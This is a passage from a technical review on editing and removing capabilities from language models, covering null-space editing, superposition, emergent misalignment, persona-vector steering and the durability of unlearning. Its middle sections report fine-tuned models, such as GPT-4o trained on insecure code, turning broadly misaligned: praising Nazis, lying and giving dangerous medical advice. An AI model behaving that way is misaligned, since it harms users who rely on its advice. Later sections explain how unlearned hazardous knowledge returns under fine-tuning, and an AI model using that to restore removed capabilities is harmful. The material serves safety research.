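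MEMIT balances two aims, inserting the new fact and disturbing the old ones as little as possible. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replace the second aim with a strict rule, that an edit must have no effect at all on a sample of preserved keys. Let *K*₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. AlphaEdit finds a matrix *P* that removes from any vector the part that the preserved keys span, so that *PK*₀ = 0. It then applies every change Δ in the form Δ*P*, and

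(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

The directions that *P* keeps make up the null space. AlphaEdit needs to compute *P* only once, and applying it in an existing editor takes one line of code.

AlphaEdit's projection stops an edit from leaking onto preserved keys, but it can increase leakage onto unprotected ones. Suppose keys have three dimensions, the preserved keys span the first two, and the edited key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). A plain edit would leak 60% of its size onto a preserved key at (1, 0, 0) and 80% onto an unprotected key at (0, 0, 1). AlphaEdit projects the edited key to (0, 0, 0.8), so nothing leaks onto the preserved keys. However, the edit must then be stronger along the third dimension to have its full effect, which raises the leakage onto the unprotected key to 125%.

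AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, so in practice some edits are weaker instead. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that this happens most when the edited key lies largely among the preserved directions. If the key were (1, 0, 0), the projection would reduce it to zero and the edit would be impossible. If the preserved keys also covered the third dimension, no edit would be possible.

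In their own tests, Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B, and the edited model produced 98.9% of them, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six general language tasks were unchanged after 3,000 facts, by which point the older methods had ruined the model. They suggest that the same projection might one day strengthen a capability such as mathematics or biochemistry without weakening others.

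Even so, the edits affected neighbouring facts, which they should have left alone. Llama-3-8B passed 89.5% of the tests on these facts before editing and 67.9% afterwards, which is still better than the 51.6% with MEMIT. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so a neighbouring fact outside the sample has no protection of its own.

### When the preserved keys fill the space

The space of keys has far fewer than 100,000 dimensions, so 100,000 keys can easily span all of it, and Liu and colleagues note that they typically do. The true null space then contains only the zero vector, so the strict rule would forbid every edit.

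AlphaEdit avoids this by treating directions that the preserved keys use only slightly as unused. Fang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01 on a measure of how strongly the sample uses each direction. Every edit can then disturb the preserved facts a little. Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance in Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits and found that it kept growing, often exceeding the disturbance from MEMIT.

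They then tested much longer series of edits. The table gives the share of inserted facts that each model produced. BetaEdit, their own method, restores a penalty for disturbing the preserved keys and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also covers past edits.

| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
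| Llama-3-8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

AlphaEdit failed completely on the two newer models at a point where MEMIT still worked, but it did better than MEMIT on GPT-J. Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. AlphaEdit also lasted longer on a second collection of facts, so these failures don't show that the method is ineffective in general.

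Liu and colleagues' results may differ from the original ones largely because they changed the weights many more times. Fang and colleagues inserted facts in batches of 100, so 2,000 facts took 20 changes. Liu and colleagues inserted one fact at a time, so 5,000 facts took 5,000 changes. If each change slightly affects other behaviours, the second experiment had 250 times as many chances to disturb them.

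BetaEdit's results are good by comparison, but its edits still leak considerably. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on unrelated facts had fallen by about half, from 21.8% to 10.2%. Its MMLU score barely reflected this loss and, at 57.4, was close to its score after 300 edits.

A developer who draws the preserved keys from a narrow sample such as Wikipedia therefore leaves mathematics and code unprotected, but a broad sample leaves no room for an edit. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) mentions several newer methods that change the projection as edits accumulate, but all of them use an approximate null space and allow some leakage.

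### Does superposition rule out a clean edit?

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, draw a stronger conclusion. Most of their paper is about why fine-tuning on a narrow task damages general abilities, but one part argues that no subset of a model's parameters can contain a capability and nothing else. They write each row of a weight matrix as a sum of feature directions:

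row *j* = (sum of *c*ₐ*f*ₐ over the features of the target capability) + (sum of *c*ᵦ*f*ᵦ over all other features)

Here *f* is a feature's direction and *c* is how strongly the row responds to it. If any *c*ᵦ is nonzero, changing the row to alter the target also alters the model's response to some other feature. Chen and colleagues argue that superposition makes each row respond to many features, so the second sum is never zero and every edit to a chosen set of rows also affects features other than the target.

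This assumes that the model's features are directions that combine by addition, and that there are many more features than dimensions. Chen and colleagues also assume that each layer behaves approximately like a linear map, and that this map splits exactly into idealised rows with one feature each. They call the last assumption the virtual sparse weight hypothesis and present it as a simplification to make the mathematics manageable. The first two assumptions are common in the field, though nobody has counted the features of a large model.

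If a model has more features than dimensions, some features must overlap, but not every feature has to overlap with another. For example, four features can fit in three dimensions with one on its own axis and the other three in the plane at right angles to it. An edit along that axis would leave the other three unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in their toy networks were dedicated to a single feature and others were shared by several. Superposition rules out a model in which every capability is perfectly isolated at once, but a developer who wants to remove only one capability might still be able to do so without affecting the others.

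The argument also doesn't establish how large the leakage is. Chen and colleagues describe each row as responding strongly to a few features and negligibly to the rest. A coupling of 0.001 is enough to support their conclusion but would be harmless in most uses.

Some ablations, such as removing the mathematics heads from Qwen-2.5-7B or the Chinese neurons from Mistral, have caused very little measurable leakage into other capabilities. These results are compatible with superposition, because small overlaps produce small leaks. They also show that the mere presence of leakage is a poor reason to give up on separating capabilities.

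Leakage that a benchmark barely detects can also matter later. Chen and colleagues' geometry helps explain how. A model picks the token with the highest score, so a leak changes the answer only if it lifts another token above the correct one. Suppose the correct token leads by 3 and each edit narrows the lead by 0.1. An accuracy test would detect no change over the first 29 edits, but the answer would be wrong after the 31st. If many answers have similar leads, they will fail at about the same time. This may partly explain why edited models seem to work normally for hundreds or thousands of edits and then collapse, although none of these studies tests the idea directly.

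The leakage from removing a capability probably depends on what the capability consists of. The heads that carry numbers into a sum perform one step that every calculation needs, so a developer can disable arithmetic with one change, and only that change causes leakage. Knowledge of virology consists of many separate associations. Erasing 1,000 of them, each with an overlap of 0.03 and a random sign, would disturb an unrelated key by about as much as a full edit aimed at it. If the associations share a direction, as facts about one subject might well do, the disturbance could be up to thirty times larger.

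## When training on a narrow task changes behaviour broadly

Overlapping directions explain how an edit can disturb behaviours unrelated to its target, but not why the disturbance sometimes resembles the target. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

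Leakage therefore has at least two causes. One is superposition, which makes unrelated behaviours overlap inside the model, so training one can shift another in either direction. Another is that several behaviours can have a common cause inside the model, so training that strengthens this cause to produce one behaviour also strengthens the others. For example, a general readiness to harm the user would make both insecure code and bad medical advice more likely. A more precise edit would reduce leakage from superposition, but it may not reduce leakage from a common cause, because strengthening that cause is a good way to fit the training data.

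### Insecure code and its controls

The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Betley and colleagues then asked the model open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and used another model to judge the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was both harmful and reasonably coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate, since Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions for their interesting answers.

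In two control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a security course mostly did not either. If weights for programming had simply interfered with weights for ethics, insecure code should have done similar damage with or without that request. The difference suggests that training strengthened something related to the apparent intent behind the code.

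Later results weaken the second control. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version gives misaligned answers when the prompt mentions an educational purpose. In Nadaf's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B models trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, no less often than those trained on the ordinary insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%).

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every incorrect set caused broad misalignment, while the matching correct sets did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on a reasoning model, even though a reward carries far less information than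 a written example.

How common the effect is depends on the data and the model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and counted a model as affected if the insecure version scored significantly worse. Only two models were affected in both of two training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters, but training on reckless medical advice affected all 12. This difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict with Turner and colleagues (2025), who used bad advice and found the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, larger models were more susceptible to both kinds of data. The medical result is partly unsurprising, because many of the test questions were about harm and safety.

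### A direction that several models share

Wang and colleagues summarise two studies that looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. In one, Turner and colleagues found that a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix is enough. This adapter writes in only one direction, so it can hardly contain separate instructions for crime, medicine and politics, and must mostly be activating something the model already has.

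Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to the original model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing the part of the activations that lies along it made many separately trained models more aligned, including models trained on other data.

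Wang and colleagues studied what such directions represent using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, here 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on bad data, then tested each by adding it to GPT-4o's activations. The most effective feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models and traced them to web pages about villains and domination (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

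Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious one lowers the loss by making the bad training answers more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects. A partial loss of good character may also contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* identifies features that become less active in misaligned models and shows that reactivating them realigns those models. Many of these features, when suppressed in the original model, do little to misalign it.

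A single shared cause probably doesn't explain all broad misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted misalignment directions from versions of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on different data. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The earlier agreement may therefore have arisen partly because the training sets were all framed as requests for advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice datasets as code, or the reverse, while keeping their content, the effect fell by about half on average.

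Li and colleagues could also predict which prompts would elicit misaligned answers. Prompts whose activations in the original model were close to the training data's average produced more harmful answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance from that average and harmfulness. They take this as evidence against an evil persona, because models told to act evil did not show the pattern on average. But results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 for the evil instruction and −0.65 for the fine-tuned model. A persona could also be stronger in some contexts than in others, so the distance result is better evidence that any shared cause is limited in scope than that there is none.

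Nadaf's experiment gives more direct evidence that the cause exists before fine-tuning. He had Qwen2.5-14B process identical answers after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The main directions of difference overlapped heavily across four subjects, including code. Removing these directions throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Removing random directions changed nothing. These results come from a single model.

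### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

A small invented model shows how training can favour a broad change that nobody asked for. Let the tendency to give bad advice be

medicine: 3*g* + *n*

every other subject: 3*g*

where *g* is a weight that all subjects share and *n* is a weight that affects medicine alone. Both start at 0, and training has to raise the medical tendency to 3. Moving only *n* would take a change of 3, while moving only *g* would take a change of 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect, so *g* moves three times as far as *n*, and training stops at *g* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.3. Bad advice in every other subject has then risen to 2.7, although the training data contained none of it. Even if the two weights had equal effects, half of the change would spread.

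According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), Soligo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in real models, where the general solution needs a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one and is more stable. Soligo and colleagues suppressed the broad behaviour with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, but the behaviour returned after a little training without the penalty. The invented model behaves the same way. A penalty on change in other subjects pushes *g* towards 0 and *n* towards 3. If someone then removes the penalty and trains for still worse medical advice, each step adds nine times as much through *g* as through *n*.

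Changing how fast the model learns doesn't reliably lead to the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no convincing case of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere.

Stopping training early has worked better, at least for code. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during training. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task without significant misalignment. With medical advice, broad misalignment appeared much earlier, and no version that had learned 90% of the task behaved normally on the general test. Early stopping may hide the misalignment in some models. Under adversarial prompts, the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

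### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy that uses the shared cause directly. The model answers a set of questions under an instruction to be evil and again under an instruction to be helpful. The average difference in activations at a chosen layer is the persona vector *e*. Ordinary steering subtracts it to suppress the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning,

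*h*(steered) = *h* + α*e*

and leaves it out afterwards. Adding an evil vector to prevent evil behaviour sounds backwards, but it means that the weights no longer have to move in that direction to fit the data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In the invented model, if steering supplies 2 of the 3 units, training has to supply only 1, and *g* stops at 0.3 instead of 0.9. If steering supplies all 3, training changes nothing, and the bad medical advice disappears along with the vector.

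Kaczér and colleagues compared this with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the model on harmful answers in four subjects (code, law, medicine and security), then counted its harmful answers to general questions and to new questions in the trained subject. The ideal remedy would reduce harmful answers to general questions without reducing those in the trained subject. The table gives averages over the four subjects, with one training run for each.

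| Remedy during training | General questions | Trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 1.0% | 36.3% |

Preventative steering almost eliminated the broad behaviour but also weakened part of the narrow one. Harmful legal answers fell from 22.7% to 3.9%, while insecure code was as frequent as without steering. This may be because the evil vector makes bad legal advice more likely but has little effect on insecure code, so the model had to learn only the insecure code through its weights.

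The penalty weakened the narrow behaviour because Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training examples, where the model was supposed to change. It also blocked some harmless learning. On algebra problems with swapped operator symbols, ordinary fine-tuning scored about 30% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the penalty scored at most 1%. Preventative steering did no harm on those problems or on questions in Faroese, but it severely impaired reinforcement learning on mathematics. Ordinary training raised a small model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates, so a steering vector that makes those answers worse probably leaves it little to learn from.

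Persona vectors do not isolate a single behaviour either. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that steering with them only partly suppresses the targeted trait and also changes when models refuse requests. Most of these changes made the models safer, but steering against sycophancy in Llama was an exception.

Mixing in harmless examples was the only remedy in the table that kept the narrow behaviour at full strength, but a model that scores low for misalignment on general questions can still be misaligned when prompted differently. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they also instructed it to format its answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned. The harmful behaviour had spread well beyond writing code, but it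 now depended on a cue from the training data. Kaczér and colleagues selected harmless examples with answers that misaligned models were unlikely to give, so their models may do better on such a test.

### One name, several behaviours

These results complicate any attempt to edit a model's behaviours separately, as one might edit parts of a program. An editor might list "writes insecure code" as a single behaviour, but it may come partly from a habit specific to code and partly from a disposition that also affects the model's advice about money and health. Editing that disposition will change everything that depends on it, even if the edit changes few weights.

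"Misaligned" may cover several distinct behaviours. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend crimes more often without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire did reduce its accuracy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed.

Retraining can sometimes reverse the broad change without fully reversing the narrow one. Wang and colleagues took a model that insecure code had made misaligned and retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice. Both nearly eliminated the misaligned answers within 35 training steps, but the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often. This speed may not be typical. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that an apparently immediate recovery in its experiments depended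 largely on differences in the length of the training answers.

The effects of deleting a behaviour can spread in the same way. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training two 7-billion-parameter models to stop refusing requests in one subject also made them misaligned in others. The misalignment was greater in subjects that the models' early layers represented similarly to the target subject. Adding a small amount of retain data from the affected subjects largely reversed it while keeping refusals in the target subject low. This remedy requires knowing which subjects the edit has affected, and those are hard to predict from the name of the deleted behaviour.

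## Whether a removed capability is gone or only suppressed

After an edit, a model that used to answer 70% of virology questions correctly may answer only 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have it but no longer use it to answer. The difference matters most when other people can download the weights, because they can retrain the model.

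A score far below chance suggests suppression, as with the CLIP model that reliably mislabelled handwritten digits after task-vector subtraction. Suppression and removal could both produce a score at chance.

Comparing the edited model's answers with those of a model that never saw the material doesn't settle the question either. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to remove facts about invented authors from a Llama-2 model. They counted a removal as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the edited model from one trained without those facts, based on the probabilities each assigned to right and wrong answers. Four ordinary unlearning methods failed. The method that passed with the least damage to other answers put examples of wrong answers into the prompt and changed no weights, so the facts were still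 in the model.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

A relearning test fine-tunes the edited model on a fixed amount of forget data and then measures its score again. This fine-tuning also teaches the model something new, so in the invented example below, the original model and a model that never saw the material receive the same fine-tuning.

| Model (invented numbers) | Before retraining | After retraining |
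|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% |
| Edited | 26% | 65% |
| Never trained on virology | 26% | 35% |

The last two models look identical before retraining. The never-trained model then gains 9 points, which is roughly what the data can teach, while the edited model gains 39. Most of that gain must come from something the edit left in the weights. Using the scores after retraining, a simple measure is

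share recovered = (edited − never trained) / (original − never trained) = (65 − 35) / (71 − 35) ≈ 0.83

A value of 0 means that the edited model performs no better than one that never learned the material, at least after this amount of retraining. The retraining has to be reasonably strong, because weak retraining makes any edit look durable. Training a second model without the material takes a lot of compute, so many studies omit this comparison or use a substitute.

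### Scrambling activations and flattening predictions

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a widely used unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). It starts by drawing a random direction *u* of length 1 and multiplying it by a constant *c*. This gives a fixed target vector, which has no meaning. Training then minimises

loss = ‖*h*(forget) − *cu*‖² + α · ‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖²

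where *h* is the vector for a token at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model, and α sets how strongly to protect the retain set. The first term pushes the vector for every forget token towards the same target. The second keeps the vectors for retain tokens where they were.

If RMU training succeeds, a question about one virus produces nearly the same vector as a question about another, so later layers can't use that vector to select the right answer. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) notes that RMU can lower scores on WMDP's biology questions without greatly lowering MMLU scores. But RMU acts on a small window of MLP layers, as *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes, so the other layers may still store information about viruses.

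RMU can use a chosen target direction instead of a random one. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that using a direction associated with truth made two 7-billion-parameter models more truthful on a separate test while they unlearned hazardous material. So the choice of target, which is unrelated to the capability being removed, can also change other behaviours.

Entropy maximisation works on the model's predictions instead. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

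entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. It is highest when they are all equal. On forget text, training moves each prediction towards equal probabilities, and on retain text it continues as normal.

*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) distinguishes this from lowering the probability of the right answer. The table shows an invented model with four possible tokens, the first of which is correct.

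| Prediction | Probabilities | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 |
| Correct token suppressed | 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 |
| Entropy maximised | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 |

In the second row, the model has become more certain, but of a wrong answer. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) recommends maximising entropy partly because the usual goal, imitating a model retrained without the forget data, is poorly defined for free text. Nobody can predict what such a model would write, and it might invent answers. Equal probabilities are an exact target, but they don't resemble real ignorance, because a model never trained on virology would still write ordinary sentences about it.

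### Facts that come back

In a relearning test, retraining can accidentally teach the model the answers it is later tested on. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others. For example, they retrain it on the years of some twentieth-century events and then test it on the years of different events. Knowing one year doesn't help the model guess another, so if accuracy on the events left out of retraining returns to its old level, the information must have been in the weights.

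Under a strict definition, a fact has been removed only if the weights after unlearning have zero mutual information with it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the original training text had reflected that, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Testing can reveal that information remains but can't prove that none does.

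Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama-3-8B. One of the others, gradient difference, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and the other trains the model on wrong answers. They tuned each method to cost at most 5% of the model's accuracy on material it should keep. They then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the edited model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

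For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because correct guesses count towards it. If the original model scored 60% and the edited one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the edited model would have regained only 80% of the original's advantage over guessing, which would still mean that most of the information remained.

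Stronger unlearning didn't remove the information. Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, yet accuracy on the removed years was still high after retraining. The need to protect other abilities therefore can't explain why the information survived.

They also checked that the test detects information known to be present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left whatever the first half had stored untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays rose from 35% after unlearning to 83% after retraining on other birthdays.

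When they taught the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers held up much better, with recovery rates below 35%, although RMU's rate was still high. The same kind of retraining raised a model that had never learned the birthdays to at most 31.2%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts make unlearning look more durable than it is. LACUNA's more encouraging results, in which some removed phone numbers stayed removed, may have the same problem, since the models learned those numbers in additional training.

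The test suits facts better than capabilities. Deeb and Roger say it doesn't cover a capability such as coding, because practising some programming tasks teaches skills that help with others. It is hard to test whether a capability is gone without comparing the edited model with one that was never trained on it.

### Pruned concepts in other neurons

Other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones, even though deleting neurons looks more permanent than retraining them. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, studied DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, after fine-tuning it to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its neurons by how distinctively each responded to place names, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same task.

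The model's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034 after the deletion and rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. Neurons that responded strongly to place names were most common in the last layer before the deletion and in a middle layer after retraining. The neurons that took over often already responded to something similar. One had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", and after retraining it also responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

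Part of the move to earlier layers may result from Lo and colleagues ranking neurons relative to one another. The deletion removed many of the highest-ranked neurons in the last layer, so neurons elsewhere would have moved up the ranking anyway. The ranking was also a poor guide to importance in another model, DistilGPT2. Deleting the top half of the ranking lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

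The experiment shows that a large initial drop in performance is no evidence that a deletion will last. It doesn't show that knowledge of place names survived the deletion, because the retraining used the full set of labelled examples, which could have taught the task again, and there was no never-trained model for comparison. Deletion removes one way of doing a task, and nearby neurons with related features make it easier for the model to learn another. The mathematics heads may be even easier to replace, since another head would only have to learn to carry the numbers.

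### Models that never read the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set the reference standard for removal by training models from scratch on filtered data. The models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of two filters discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weaker filter used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that contained those terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute, and general test scores did not noticeably fall.

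O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it throughout. The researchers report more than ten times the resistance achieved by the best methods applied after training, whose effects earlier studies had usually undone within a few hundred steps.

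One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains LoRA adapters that turn the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned circuit-broken and filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of biological threats, but the filtered models did not improve. The Wikipedia text therefore can't have supplied the knowledge, so circuit breaking must have suppressed it rather than removed it. A user who fine-tunes a circuit-broken model for an unrelated purpose could undo the protection by accident.

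Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with information in the prompt. A developer who controls access could make use of filtering's weakness by giving trusted users a database of the withheld material while everyone else uses the same model without it.

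Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for habits. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can learn a habit such as toxicity without precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, a capability such as arithmetic, which draws on many kinds of text, would be hard to filter out.

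The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so there was not much knowledge for filtering to prevent. Some questions can also be guessed, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also used a subset that other models couldn't guess from the options alone, and a version that scored each answer separately. They acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much fine-tuning. Someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, so the main obstacle may be getting good data.

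### Distilling an edited model into a new network

Retraining on filtered data requires someone to label the whole training set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar durability with less labelling. They first tested whether training a model to copy the outputs of one that never learned a capability is enough to remove that capability durably. One small model learned both English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until the two matched almost perfectly. They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle.

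All three models now behaved almost identically, but when Lee and colleagues retrained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned much faster than the new network and the oracle, which learned at about the same rate. The same happened when the capability to remove was multiplication and division. Even training on perfect outputs had left something in the old model's weights that helped it relearn.

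This result suggests a use for distillation, which means training one network to copy another's predictions. An unlearning method first suppresses the capability, and a new network then learns to copy the suppressed model's predictions. The new network starts with no knowledge of Korean, and those predictions give it little to learn from. It can even train on Korean text without learning much Korean, because it copies the suppressed model's uninformative predictions rather than the text itself.

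Lee and colleagues applied unlearning with gradient difference, entropy maximisation and RMU, then distilled each resulting model into another network. In every case, the distilled network relearned more slowly than the model that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases about as slowly as one trained on filtered data. The result depends on how well the unlearning works. On arithmetic, entropy maximisation kept accuracy at 80% on addition and subtraction and cut it to 1.3% on multiplication and division. RMU did worse on both, at 62% and 6.8%, and its unlearning was less durable after distillation.

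Distilling into an entirely new network costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one instead:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(suppressed) + α · β · *N*

where *N* is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. With α = 0.6, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Distillation then repairs the damaged network. More damage gave more durability but needed more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the compute, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels.

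These were small models, and removing Korean while keeping English is a favourable case, since models already tend to keep languages apart. The method did less well on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues think this is because they distilled too briefly, on text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data. That is plausible, but they did not test it with a longer run.

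### What a guarantee would cover

More recent evidence still suggests that removal after training is often shallow. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on removing information from models or preventing them from learning it, and ran their own experiments on images and text. In one experiment, they removed a class from an image classifier and then tried to recover it through small changes to the weights. Models edited by gradient ascent and by another approximate method behaved very differently from a model retrained without the class, but a model fine-tuned on the remaining data stayed close to the retrained one.

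Certified unlearning tries to replace such tests with a proof. The usual version adds noise while fine-tuning on the retained data, and guarantees that for any set *S* of possible weights,

Pr(unlearned weights are in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · Pr(retrained weights are in *S*) + ζ

and the same with the two sides exchanged. The "retrained" model trains from scratch without the forget set. If ε and ζ are both 0, unlearning is equivalent to retraining. Zhang and colleagues use this kind of guarantee to limit how much a model can recover when its weights change.

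The inequality applies to relearning because *S* can be the set of weights from which a particular attack succeeds. If ε = 0.1, ζ = 0.01, and the attack works on 5% of retrained models, it can work on at most 1.105 × 5% + 1%, or about 6.5%, of unlearned models.

Such a proof covers only the listed training examples, and other data may also have taught the capability. Lee and colleagues note that researchers who remove capabilities usually work with a forget set that illustrates the capability and need not come from the training data. If a developer certifies the removal of 1,000 virology papers while textbooks containing the same facts remain in the training data, a model retrained without the papers would still know those facts, so the guarantee would hold even though the knowledge remained.

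## Training models with removable parts

Data filtering removes knowledge durably, but every combination of withheld subjects needs its own training run. Removing a subject from a finished model takes much less compute, but the removal tends to be shallow. A developer can instead train one model on everything, controlling which weights learn from which text, and later delete the weights that learned a given subject.

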